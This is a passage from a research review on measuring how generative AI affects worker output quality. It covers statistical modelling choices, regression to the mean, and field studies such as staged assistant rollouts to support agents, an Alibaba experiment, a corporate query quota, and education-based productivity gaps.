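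Researchers studying whether workers benefit differently have a strong reason to include a random slope for workers, because τ is one of the things they want to measure. Leaving it out is easier to justify when they want only the average effect and have too little data to estimate τ. Even then, they can calculate how much the standard error would grow under plausible values of τ, as in the table above.

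### The dispute over treating grades as numbers

Many researchers skip the thresholds and analyse a grade of 4 as the number 4. Noy and Zhang's experiment and the one at Boston Consulting Group both reported average grades. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), by Liddell and Kruschke, describes a survey of psychology articles, drawn from three journals, that mentioned "Likert", a common type of rating scale. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated it as numerical. The habit has since weakened a little. In a sample of 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, Syiem and Velloso found ten analyses that used cumulative models, but 319 of 527 standard tests treated ratings as evenly spaced.

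Liddell and Kruschke show that treating ordinal grades as ordinary numbers can lead an analysis to report effects that don't exist, miss effects that do, or reverse the direction of a difference. Bürkner and Vuorre attribute these errors to uneven steps between grades, lopsided distributions and differences in spread between groups. They add that averaging several ratings doesn't reliably solve the problem.

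An invented example shows how the average grade can fall even when average quality rises. Hidden quality follows a bell curve, and a lenient grader separates the five grades at quality values of −2, −1.5, −1 and −0.5. Work without AI content has a mean quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while work with AI content has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The average grade is 4.44 without AI content and 4.27 with it. Excellent work can't score above 5, but bad work still loses marks, so the wider spread in quality lowers the average grade.

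The basic cumulative model would make the same mistake because it assumes that hidden quality has the same spread at every level of AI content. To correct this, the model must also estimate the spread, and Bürkner and Vuorre show how to fit such a version. Random slopes help if the extra spread comes from differences between workers, but not if it comes from differences between pieces by the same worker. An employer might also care more about the lower average grade than about hidden quality, for instance if a terrible report does more harm than a brilliant one does good.

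Defenders of linear models reply that these models usually give the right answer even when their assumptions are somewhat wrong. If the average of the hidden quality changes but its spread doesn't, the average grade will always move in the right direction. A difference of half a grade is also easier to understand than an odds ratio. Reanalyses don't always show that the choice of model matters much. Syiem and Velloso reanalysed nine workload ratings from a virtual reality experiment with 102 observations. The original analysis had found no significant differences between four ways of learning a task, while the cumulative models found two. But those models made 27 comparisons with the reference group, and one or two would be significant by chance. Syiem and Velloso describe the disagreement between the two methods' confidence intervals as minor.

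Oren and colleagues recently defended a linear model without random slopes. In their study, 100 clinicians rated case descriptions of patients on a scale from 1 to 3. Descriptions that a language model wrote from a detailed plan of the disorder scored about 1.1 points higher than those it wrote from basic facts about the patient. They say that a cumulative model was unstable with only three grades and many ratings at the extremes, and gave similar results with larger standard errors. They left out random slopes because each clinician rated only a few descriptions of each kind, and call this choice "more conservative".

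The first part of this defence is reasonable, although standard errors in log odds and in rating points aren't directly comparable. The claim about random slopes is probably backwards, because leaving them out usually makes standard errors too small. Leaving them out hardly matters for the main result. The reported standard error is about 0.03. If clinicians' slopes had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which is large on a three-point scale, the standard error would rise to about 0.06, and the difference would still be about 18 times as large. But an effect a tenth the size would fall from 3.4 standard errors to 1.8 and no longer be significant at the 5% level.

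Researchers who are unsure which kind of model to use can fit and report both. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) does this for people's ratings of live captions, where up to 37% of the understanding ratings were at the top of the scale. All its models had random intercepts only, so comparing them can show the effect of how the ratings are treated, but not the effect of leaving out random slopes.

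### Separating workers from their AI use

A model with a random intercept for each worker still relies partly on differences between heavy and light users, not just on comparisons within each worker, because it assumes that the intercepts are unrelated to how much AI content people use. Anna and Ben, the invented analysts in the earlier example, both did better on the part with more AI content, but Ben used more than Anna and had lower grades overall. If the variance of the intercepts were four times the variance of the noise, a linear model with random intercepts would estimate a slope of almost exactly zero from their grades.

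The solution is to split AI content use into two variables. One is the worker's average use, x̄ᵢ, and the other is how far each piece of work differs from that average. In place of βx, the model then has:

β_within × (x − x̄ᵢ) + β_between × x̄ᵢ

For Anna and Ben, the within-worker slope is 0.2 points for every ten percentage points of AI content, and the between-worker slope is −0.32. The random slope should go on the within-worker part, so that it describes how each person's grades change with their own use. Separating the two parts removes the influence of stable traits, such as general ability, from the within-worker slope.

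Random effects don't remove confounding that varies from one piece of work to the next, and this confounding can make workers' slopes differ even when AI affects everyone's work equally. Suppose AI content has a true slope of 0.5 for everyone. Half of the workers use more AI on parts they find easy, which raises their measured slopes by 0.4, and the other half use more on parts they find hard, which lowers theirs by 0.4. The measured slopes are then 0.9 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A researcher would conclude that some workers benefit much more than others, although they differ only in which parts they use more AI on. If the researcher instead set the amount of AI content in each part at random, the same model would estimate real differences in benefit.

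## What happens when firms deploy AI

Firms often introduce AI tools in stages, change the rules for using them and keep records of how customers respond. Researchers can use these records to test whether the gains in graded tasks also appear in real work, where quality means satisfied customers, solved problems or sales.

### A staged rollout to support agents

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large company that sells business software. Most of the agents were in the Philippines. They answered technical questions from small American businesses in text chats that took about 40 minutes on average. An assistant based on GPT-3 suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Its developers had trained it on past chats and given extra weight to those of the best agents. Agents could edit or ignore any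 suggestion.

Most of the rollout took place in late 2020 and early 2021. Agents had to attend a three-hour training session first, and only two people ran the sessions, so members of the same team got the assistant in different months. This staggering makes a fair comparison possible.

The researchers estimated that the assistant helped agents resolve 0.30 more issues per hour, a gain of 15%. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compared the change in each agent's results after getting the assistant with the change over the same months among agents who didn't have it, and they adjusted for time in the job. Simpler comparisons would be misleading. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 issues per hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it, but the first group had already resolved 2.0 per hour before the assistant arrived. Comparing agents only with their own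 past would also mislead, because agents improve with experience. Even without AI, new agents went from about 1.8 issues per hour to 2.5 within eight to ten months.

The comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Managers decided who went to training and when, so this may not be true if they chose agents who were about to improve anyway. To check, the researchers replaced each agent's start date with the date the first person on their team got access, which depends less on a manager's opinion of that agent. The estimated gain rose to 0.55. The company had also run a randomised pilot with about 50 agents, with similar results. But the researchers had no data on the pilot's control group, so they compared the treated agents with everyone else who lacked the assistant, which loses most of the benefit of randomising.

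| Outcome | Average before AI | Change with access |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 |
| Chats per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points, not significant |
| Net promoter score | 80 | −0.12 points, effectively zero |

The share of chats resolved and the net promoter score (the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who would not) changed little. Issues resolved per hour equal chats per hour multiplied by the share resolved. Chats per hour rose by about 15% and the share resolved by less than 2%, so nearly all of the gain in issues resolved per hour came from agents handling more chats.

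The assistant may still have been able to improve quality. Bonuses made up an estimated 20–40% of a typical agent's pay and depended on targets such as chats per hour, which gave agents a reason to spend the time they saved on more customers. Customers also became more polite and asked for a supervisor less often, which suggests that conversations improved. The quality figures cover fewer agents than the speed figures because some subcontractors didn't record them consistently.

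During outages of the AI assistant, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The estimates are noisy and measure only speed, but they suggest that agents had learned from the assistant's advice. If so, comparing the same agent's chats with and without AI would understate the benefit of AI, because some of that benefit carries over into the chats without it.

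### Better ratings but no fewer repeat contacts

The Alibaba experiment has a stronger design because the company assigned access at random. The 5,940 agents in it had less than a year in the job and dealt with refunds, exchanges and late deliveries on the shopping site Taobao. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave 2,895 of them an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. The other 3,045 worked without it.

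Ni and colleagues measured quality in two ways. After a chat, customers could rate the service from 1 to 5. The company also recorded whether a customer came back about the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of going from no use to use in every chat |
|---|---|---|
| Customer rating (average 3.46) | +0.042 points | +0.184 points |
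| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 (average 35%) | −1.2 percentage points | −5.4 percentage points |
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the whole chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Repeat contact within three days | No significant change | No significant change |

Giving agents access to AI suggestions raised ratings slightly, by about one point in total for every 24 ratings. The effect of using the suggestions is more than four times as large because agents with access used them in only a minority of their chats.

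The gap between ratings and repeat contacts most likely arose because the assistant improved the conversation but not what the agent could offer. Alibaba's procedures, which determine the refunds and exchanges an agent may approve, stayed the same during the experiment. Agents who used the assistant replied faster, and customers sent shorter messages and fewer pictures. Customers may well prefer a quick, clear chat even if their parcel is still late.

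Customers rate a chat when it ends, often before they can know whether the solution will work, while a repeat contact reflects what happened afterwards. Only about 15% of chats receive a rating, but access hardly changed how often customers left one, so this shouldn't bias the comparison much. The repeat-contact measure misses customers who gave up and includes some whose problem no agent could have solved in three days.

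At Alibaba, AI raised customers' ratings of the service with no apparent change in repeat contacts, so a manager who looked at only one of these measures would misjudge its effect. The result resembles that of the strategy case at Boston Consulting Group, where AI made recommendations more coherent but less often correct. Alibaba's customers did better on average, though, because presentation improved with no overall loss in substance. The lack of improvement in solving problems may not carry over to consulting or law, where there are fewer fixed rules and better analysis can change the advice itself.

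In the two customer service studies, customer satisfaction rose at Alibaba but not at the software company. The chats were very different, lasting about eight minutes for a parcel problem at Alibaba and 40 minutes for a technical problem at the software company, and so were the survey questions. Neither study's main analysis found that AI significantly improved the average rate at which problems were solved. In both studies, the averages combine gains in quality for the weakest agents with losses for the strongest.

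### Agents who follow more of the suggestions

Agents at the software company followed 38% of the AI's suggestions on average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a suggestion as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar. Few large workplace studies come closer to measuring how much AI content workers use, but this figure is the share of the AI's suggestions that agents kept, not the share of their messages that came from AI.

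The researchers sorted agents into five groups by how many suggestions they followed in their first month. After getting the assistant, the group that followed the fewest resolved about 10% more issues per hour, and the group that followed the most resolved close to 25% more. The pattern was clearest for speed and weaker for quality, as measured by the share of chats resolved and customer satisfaction.

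Agents chose how many of the AI's suggestions to follow, and those who benefited most may have followed more because the suggestions helped them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the agents least inclined to follow suggestions at first became more willing over the next five months. They would not expect this if those agents had been right to ignore the AI. But the most skilled agents also followed more suggestions over time, even as the quality of their chats fell slightly. People may use AI more because it's easier, so increased use is poor evidence that quality has improved.

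### A target of 200 queries a month

Some employers set a minimum amount of AI use for their staff. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 office, sales and research staff an AI assistant in March 2025. The assistant could search the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. After a month, only 14.8% of staff had tried it. The company then required everyone to send at least 200 queries a month. Staff who fell short received a warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan (about 2% of average monthly pay) for repeated failures.

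The requirement got people to try the assistant. By the end of June, 59% had used it at least once. But much of the use seems to have been for show:

- Among staff who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries, and 95% sent no more than 220.
- Staff sent about 3% of the month's queries on each early workday, but 7–8% on each of the last few.
- 31% of queries were exact repeats of the same person's earlier queries that month, or had nothing to do with work.

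Some personal use is normal. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) estimates that about 10% of use of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, a workplace chatbot, is personal. The pile-up at exactly 200 and the rush before the deadline are harder to explain as ordinary work.

In July, after complaints that the target took too much time, headquarters lowered it to 100. It announced the change in a memo, which some branches treated as an order and others as a guideline. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July and eight later in the year, while 15 still enforced the old target in December. The researchers could therefore make the same kind of comparison between branches as in the support-agent study. The invented figures below illustrate the comparison for one pair of branches.

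| Branch | Queries per person in June | Queries per person in July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the target to 100 in July | 110 | 75 | −35 |
| Keeps the target at 200 | 100 | 95 | −5 |

The second branch shows how much the first branch's AI use would have changed in July, perhaps because of holidays, even without a new target. Subtracting that change from the first branch's leaves an effect of −30 queries. The first branch's higher AI use at the start doesn't affect this result, because the calculation compares only changes. Gong and colleagues combined such comparisons for all the branches from March to December.

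The lower target cut use by an estimated 29 queries per person per month, or 30%. About 26 of the 29 were repeated or off-task. Other queries fell by 2.7, which is not statistically significant. The margin of error is about nine queries either way, so the target could have cut as many as 12 useful queries or slightly increased them. Queries rated most relevant to the person's job rose by 11.5 a month.

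Sales staff sold 7% more. This figure is less certain, because it comes from just over 500 people in eight branches, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 13%. Leaving out any one branch gives a similar estimate, and before the switch, sales in the branches that switched had followed the same trend as in the others. But branches did not switch at random. A branch that acts promptly on a memo may also be quick to start a new sales campaign, for example, and with eight branches, a few such coincidences could affect the estimate.

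The time saved looks too small to explain a 7% rise. Even if each query took five minutes, 29 fewer queries would save about two and a half hours, or 1.5% of a 160-hour working month. That saving would fit the lower end of the interval. A larger effect would need another cause, such as sales staff no longer rushing to send queries in the last days of the month, when they might otherwise be closing deals. Gong and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

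The result also provides little evidence about AI content, because query counts, like message counts, don't measure how much of the answers people keep. The researchers could read the queries but couldn't see whether staff used the answers. Their study is good evidence that a high quota can waste people's time, but it doesn't show whether sales staff would have sold more or less by putting more AI material into their work.

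It also can't show whether the company should have had a target at all, because the original 200-query requirement applied to every branch at once, leaving no comparison group. Without that requirement, many of the people who later asked useful questions might never have opened the assistant.

### Counting activity in office software

Other employers measure use similarly. According to *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), Microsoft's reports for companies count someone as an active user of its Copilot assistant after one deliberate action in 28 days. A "power user" has used Copilot in at least nine of the past twelve weeks and averages 15 or more actions a week. Under both definitions, a draft would count the same whether it was excellent or discarded.

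Heavy users also tend to have different jobs from light users. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT use inside companies, found that trainees and people early in their careers send eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm. Managers and executives send fewer than average. Differences in work quality between heavy and light users within a firm would therefore partly reflect differences in seniority.

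A 2026 study by Microsoft Research partly avoids this problem by looking at changes over time. According to Collab365 Spaces' *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions*, it examined people who used AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks and found that when they started using AI, their actions in productivity apps rose by 21.2% and their communication actions by 7.1%. Stable differences between people, such as seniority, can't explain these rises, but a change in workload could. For example, an analyst who starts a large report may do more editing and use AI more in the same month.

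Even if AI caused the whole increase, more actions don't mean better work, because someone who spends an hour correcting a bad AI draft also performs many actions.

Microsoft's randomised trial of Copilot found much smaller changes, though it measured different things. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports that workers with a licence edited 1.6% more Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, and that the increase was 3.9% among those who used Copilot. Workers with a licence also completed Word documents 6% faster on average, mainly because they finished more documents quickly. The number that took more than a week did not fall. The average time may therefore have dropped because people wrote more short documents, rather than because they finished long ones faster. Neither result measures the quality of the documents.

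### More code than finished software

Researchers can more easily follow work from first draft to users in software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang on developers who use AI tools. Their coding activity rose by up to 180%, but they started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases than developers without AI. AI use also led to more releases in popular app stores, without a corresponding rise in downloads or user reviews.

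The researchers attribute the gap between code written and code released to the fact that people still do many of the later steps. Suppose a team writes 100 changes to its software each week and has time to review 130. If AI raises the number of changes to 280, the team can still release only 130. Code written would rise by 180% and code released by only 30%, even if all the extra code were excellent.

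Reviewers under that kind of pressure can let the queue grow, which delays good work, or check each change less carefully, which lets more mistakes through. Heavier use of AI by one group can therefore lower the quality of the final product even when each person's output is as good as before. This effect would not show up in an experiment that grades individual pieces of work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows developers at a company with a "2x" mandate and counts their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers were active on 13% more days and opened 59% more pull requests per active day. Combined, these increases meant colleagues had about 80% more proposed changes to review from each developer.

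The flat downloads and reviews reflect users' opinions more directly, but they are also ambiguous. People have limited time for new apps, so total downloads might barely rise even if the new apps were as good as the old ones. Developers may also use AI to build apps whose audiences were previously too small to justify the effort. Still, the figures show that counting code, or even releases, would greatly exaggerate what customers gained.

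### Trials in government and complaints about "workslop"

Users' opinions of office assistants are a poor guide to results. A British government trial of Microsoft's Copilot, reported in iGuRu.gr's *Microsoft 365 Copilot δεν υπάρχει σαφή αύξηση της παραγωγικότητας* (2025), found no clear rise in productivity, although users were satisfied with its help in summarising meetings and writing emails. Copilot sped up some routine tasks but slowed down more complex ones.

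*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed staff at a US state transport department before and after a pilot of Copilot, which 81% of them had previously used little or not at all. Their rating of its usefulness fell significantly, while most of their other views hardly changed. Copilot may have done their work badly, or they may only have expected too much of it. Grading the same tasks done with and without Copilot could show which explanation is right.

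Colleagues may notice problems that the user doesn't. "Workslop" means poor AI-made work that someone else has to fix. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an April 2026 Guardian article whose headline contrasts bosses who say AI boosts productivity with workers who say they are "drowning in 'workslop'". Both could be right. If AI saves the writer of a report 30 minutes but makes the report so vague that three readers each spend 15 minutes working out what it means, the firm loses 15 minutes overall.

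Surveys can show that such complaints exist, but they are much less reliable for estimating how common the problem is. People who have just repaired a colleague's bad report may be more willing to respond, which would inflate the estimate. Respondents also have to guess which documents came from AI, and they may blame it for ordinary carelessness while overlooking AI work that reads well. Because people also wrote bad reports before ChatGPT, even an accurate count would need a comparison with teams that don't have AI. A firm could get that comparison by giving the tool to randomly chosen teams and recording how long recipients spend correcting work from teams with and without it.

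## Which workers gain, and how much

In four well-known studies, people who did poorly without AI improved much more with it than people who already did well. In two of them, customers were less satisfied with the strongest workers after those workers got access to AI. These results are the main evidence for the claim that AI narrows gaps in performance.

| Study and outcome | Weaker workers | Stronger workers | Compared with |
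|---|---|---|---|
| Writing experiment, grade from 1 to 7 | +1 to 2 points | No change | Their own first grade |
| Boston Consulting Group (BCG), grades on the shoe tasks | +43% (lower half) | +17% (upper half) | Probably their own first score |
| Software support agents, issues resolved per hour | +0.5, or 36% (lowest fifth) | No significant change (top fifth) | Agents without AI in the same months |
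| Alibaba agents, customer rating from 1 to 5 | +0.81, or 37% (lowest fifth) | −0.28, or −7% (top fifth) | All agents without AI |

The last column matters as much as the two before it, because a poor comparison can make AI appear to narrow the gap between workers when it helps them all by the same amount.

### How equal gains can look unequal

A low score usually reflects some bad luck as well as low skill. The topic may have been unfamiliar, or the grader harsh. Luck tends not to repeat, so people with low scores usually score higher on the next task and people with high scores usually score lower, whether or not they have AI. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

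In the invented example below, AI raises everyone's grade by one point. Low and high scorers are two points apart on the first task, and half of that difference is luck.

| | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|
| First task, without AI | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Second task, without AI | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Second task, with AI | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Gain over their own first grade | 1.5 (38%) | 0.5 (8%) |
| Gain over similar workers without AI | 1.0 (22%) | 1.0 (18%) |

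The low scorers gain three times as many points as the high scorers when each group is compared with its own first grades, but both groups gain one point when compared with similar workers without AI. That point is a larger percentage gain for the low scorers because their baseline is lower.

A ceiling on the grading scale would make the gains look unequal again, because with a top grade of 6, the high scorers could gain at most half a point over similar workers. A control group sorted by the same first score removes regression to the mean, but removing the ceiling takes a harder task or a scale with a higher top grade.

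### Testing the four results

The consultants' figures come from the 2023 working paper on the BCG experiment. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* cites them beside an average quality gain of more than 40%, which the working paper measured against the control group. The gains of 43% for the lower half and 17% for the upper half must have a different baseline, because if they were measured against similar consultants without AI, the average gain would be 30% at most.

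The 43% and 17% figures are most likely changes from the consultants' own scores on the first task, which everyone did without AI. If so, they include regression to the mean and any difference in difficulty between the two tasks. The lower half may well have gained more, but these figures don't show how much more. The control group also did both tasks, so the consultants who used AI could be compared with those in the control group who had similar first scores.

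Noy and Zhang made this kind of comparison in their writing experiment. Grades on the first and second tasks had a correlation of 0.41 among people without ChatGPT and 0.14 among people with it. Even without ChatGPT there was a lot of regression to the mean, since someone one standard deviation above average on the first task would be expected to score only about 0.41 above average on the second. If we treat the correlations as slopes and combine them with the average gain of 0.45 standard deviations, someone who started one standard deviation below average would be expected to gain about 0.72 from ChatGPT, and someone who started one above would gain about 0.18. These figures are rough, but regression can't explain the difference between them, because it affected people both with and without ChatGPT.

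The gap narrowed largely because people's own skill had little effect on what they handed in. A third of the ChatGPT group said they submitted its first answer unedited. Another 53% said they edited before submitting, but on average they were active for only 3.3 minutes after pasting a large block of text. People who stayed active longer didn't get higher grades, and ChatGPT's users scored no better on average than its raw output. In the averaging model from the start of the report, this is close to setting *w* to 1, where every worker gets the draft's grade.

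Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured support agents' skill with an index of speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction, averaged over three months to reduce the role of luck. They also plotted issues resolved per hour for three skill groups before and after agents got the AI assistant. Output rose in all three groups, including the top group, whose output would have fallen under regression to the mean alone.

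That check covers output per hour, but the evidence that AI harmed the most skilled agents' work is a small fall in the share of problems they solved and in customer satisfaction. The index includes both measures, so the top fifth probably contained some agents who had recently been lucky with their customers.

Results by experience make the harm more believable. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues per hour with AI, while those with more than a year in the job resolved no more than before, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Regression to the mean is a poor explanation for this pattern because time in the job isn't a noisy score. AI also helped new agents become productive sooner. Agents with two months in the job did as well with AI as agents with more than six months did without it.

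The contrast between these agents looks larger in percentages than in issues resolved per hour. A gain of 0.5 issues per hour that equals 36% implies a starting level of about 1.4. The same gain would be 18% for an agent who already resolved 2.8 per hour.

### The best and worst agents at Alibaba

Regression to the mean is a more serious problem in the Alibaba results. Ni and colleagues sorted agents into fifths by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the experiment. Their reported model adjusts for each agent's usual rating and for day-to-day changes that affected everyone, but not for how each fifth would have changed without AI. The estimates therefore stay close to the raw changes among agents who got the assistant.

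| Agents by earlier rating | Average rating before AI | Change after getting AI | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 2.18 | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | 2.88 | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | 3.27 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | 3.64 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Top fifth | 4.01 | −0.16 | −0.28 |

By a rough calculation, luck would raise the top fifth's earlier average rating by almost 0.2 points and lower the bottom fifth's by the same amount. Agents had about 37 rated chats each before the experiment, and single ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so chance alone would give a typical agent's average a standard error of 1.8 ÷ √37, or about 0.3 points. With groups this far apart, errors of that size would produce those shifts.

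This distortion is large enough to explain the whole fall in the top fifth's ratings, but only about a quarter of the rise in the lowest fifth's. It could be larger, because agents with few ratings have the noisiest averages and are the most likely to land in an extreme group. The weakest agents probably did gain, though by less than 0.81 points. The ratings are poor evidence that the strongest agents lost anything.

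Measures that Ni and colleagues didn't use to sort agents give better evidence that AI harmed top agents' work. Among the top fifth of agents, access to AI raised the share of customers who came back about the same problem within three days by 0.9 percentage points. The other four groups showed no significant change. Top agents who used the suggestions also took longer to reply. The researchers think the assistant disrupted their routine. Agents handle several chats at once, and top agents with AI seemed to spend more time in other chats before returning to a customer, though this increase was significant only at the 10% level. An agent's luckiest month for ratings may also have been a month of unusually quick replies, so regression to the mean could explain part of these results too.

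The top agents used suggestions in only about 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the lowest fifth, so heavier use did not cause their trouble. Ni and colleagues estimate that going from no use to use in every chat would raise ratings by 2.1 points for the lowest fifth and lower them by 1.5 for the top fifth. Taken literally, full use would bring the worst agents up to a rating of 4.3 and the best down to 2.5. These figures extrapolate far beyond what most agents did and magnify any regression to the mean in the estimates.

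Comparing each fifth of agents who had AI with the corresponding fifth of agents who didn't would settle much of this. Alibaba's control group had more than 3,000 agents, so the experiment was large enough for this comparison.

### Gaps between people with more and less education

Sorting people by education avoids the problem, because a diploma doesn't change from one month to the next. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* reports an experiment in Argentina that compared two education groups, with 1,174 participants aged 25 to 45. The 520 in the lower group had finished high school but completed less than half of any further degree, and the 654 in the higher group had completed more than half. Within each group, a randomly chosen subset got an assistant based on GPT-4.1 for the business problem.

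| | Less education | More education | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Overall score with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Found the root cause without AI | 49.5% | 64.7% | 15.2 points |
| Found the root cause with AI | 84.1% | 88.1% | 4.0 points |

Scores are measured in standard deviations from the average of less-educated people without AI. Access to AI raised that group's score by 1.24 and the more-educated group's by 0.83, which closed about three quarters of the gap between them. Less-educated people with AI did much better than more-educated people without it. The difference between the two gains is 0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.65, so the gap clearly narrowed, but it is uncertain by how much.

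The share of the gap that AI closed also depends on the scale. For finding the root cause, AI closed 74% of the gap between the more and less educated groups in percentage points. The more educated group's odds ratio fell from 1.87 to 1.40, which closes 46% of the gap on the log-odds scale that a cumulative logit model uses. A ceiling on scores is unlikely to explain much of the narrowing, since most people with AI scored below the top band.

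Using the assistant made the two education groups' answers more alike during the task, but the groups were further apart when everyone answered questions about it without AI straight afterward. On those questions, people with less education who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had worked alone, while the more educated gained a statistically insignificant 0.07. The gap between the education groups was 0.30 among those who had worked alone and 0.20 among those who had used the assistant, a difference that could easily be chance.

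How people worked with the assistant mattered more for these later questions than for the task itself. Among people who asked it for help with many parts of the problem, those who spent less than the median time scored 1.97 on the task, and those who spent more scored 1.88. On the follow-up questions, the quicker group scored 0.07 and the slower group 0.73. People chose how long to spend, so the gap on the follow-up questions may reflect diligence or interest. Still, people can earn similar grades for their reports while differing in how well they understand them.

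*No Great Equalizer* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2023), a British experiment, found no such narrowing. In July 2023 the researchers recruited 1,041 working-age people, encouraged about half of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT, and told the rest not to. Everyone improved a harsh, badly written email, judged which of two texts on a universal basic income was more persuasive, and answered questions about a difficult passage from a law school admission test. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5.

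Encouragement to use ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.8 points for the email, 0.4 for the judgement and 1.4 for the difficult passage. The gains were about the same for people with and without a university degree, and for professionals or managers and people in other jobs. The experiment had enough participants that it would probably have detected a difference between education groups as large as the one in Argentina.

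Several features of the two experiments may explain the disagreement:

- Britain had less of a gap to close. Degree holders scored higher on all three tasks, but the difference was statistically significant only for the difficult passage.
- In Argentina the assistant already had the report that participants needed to analyse. British participants had to give ChatGPT the material and explain what they wanted.
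- Everyone in the British sample already had a ChatGPT account, as did only about 16% of the people the survey company had asked. Those without a degree may have been unusually comfortable with technology.

The Argentine assistant was also about two years newer. An experiment that gave both groups the same assistant, with and without the documents already loaded, could distinguish between some of these explanations.

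In Britain, age affected the gain from ChatGPT more than education did. People aged 35 or under had little or no advantage over those aged 51 and over without ChatGPT, but scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher with it. The younger group's extra gain was statistically significant at the 5% level only for the difficult passage. All age groups improved with ChatGPT.

Haslberger and colleagues also examined whether grades as a whole became more equal. The standard deviation of the grades, divided by the average, fell from 38% to 36% for the email and from 50% to 46% for the passage, but rose from 36% to 42% for the judgement. In points, however, grades became more spread out on all three tasks. Given the gains in the averages and a maximum grade of 5, the standard deviation must have risen by at least a tenth for the email and by more than a quarter for the passage. The ratio fell for these two tasks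 because the average rose proportionally faster than the standard deviation. One likely reason for the wider spread is that only some people followed the encouragement to use ChatGPT.

### Skill with AI

Skill with AI might predict how much a worker gains, even if education and earlier grades don't reliably do so. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tested this with 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates. For three days, the students spent at least three hours a day teaching themselves how large language models work. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except a language model. The students then took a multiple-choice exam.

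The ChatGPT group scored 56% on average, compared with 48% for the comparison group. Its advantage didn't vary significantly with students' grade averages (p = 0.59) or their scores on a test before the study period (p = 0.2). It was larger for students who were better at writing clear requests, checking the answers and refining them, a skill Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence. Beginners gained the most from ChatGPT if they had this skill, and much less if they lacked it.

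This is thin evidence for a plausible idea. The students were learning about language models, so those who were good at using chatbots may simply have been more interested in the subject. Taking an exam after self-study also differs from writing a report with AI. The paper is unclear about how chatbot skill was measured, listing it among the things students assessed for themselves but later describing it as inferred from their behaviour. Uneven dropout is another problem, since 20 students left the group without ChatGPT and only nine left the group with it. With so few students, a p-value of 0.2 can't rule out a sizeable role for prior knowledge.

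The experiment also suggests that guidance can partly replace skill with AI. Some beginners with ChatGPT received a map of which topics to study and in what order. They averaged 45%, compared with 38% for beginners who had only ChatGPT, and their scores were less spread out. The map appeared to help students with little AI skill the most, though both results were significant only at the 10% level. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. The planning prompts in the experiment by Kewenig and colleagues worked similarly, by supplying structure that people might not have thought to ask for.

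The Argentine chat logs are more direct evidence of how people's use of AI differs. More-educated participants gave the assistant more detailed guidance on how to reason about the problem. They were 6.7 percentage points more likely to open with a highly specific request and 7.5 points more likely to organise the conversation into clear steps. The researchers' measures of how people used the assistant together accounted for almost half of the variation in grades among its users. Much of that could reflect general ability or effort, which affect both the conversation and the answer.

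How often people use AI is a poor measure of how well they use it. In the British sample, 33% of men and 24% of women used ChatGPT at least once a week, yet men and women gained about the same from it. Professionals and managers also used it more often than people in other jobs but did not gain more. A firm that wants to know who can use AI well should therefore test people on a task in which some of the AI's answers contain errors, instead of counting their messages.

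### When stronger workers gain more

There is also experimental evidence for the opposite pattern, in which AI helps the strong and not the weak. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* describes a field experiment by Otis and colleagues that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant for business advice. The assistant had no significant effect on average revenue and profit, but entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well gained and those whose businesses had been doing badly lost. Regression to the mean can't explain this pattern, because it would make the stronger businesses do worse and the weaker ones do better.

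The same paper cites a university debating competition in which AI helped the stronger participants more. It also cites a study of over 160,000 software developers that found gains mainly among experienced developers. The developers chose whether to use AI, so the experienced ones may have differed in other ways. The patent trial is another partial example, since senior lawyers' judgement improved but junior lawyers' judgement, on average, did not.

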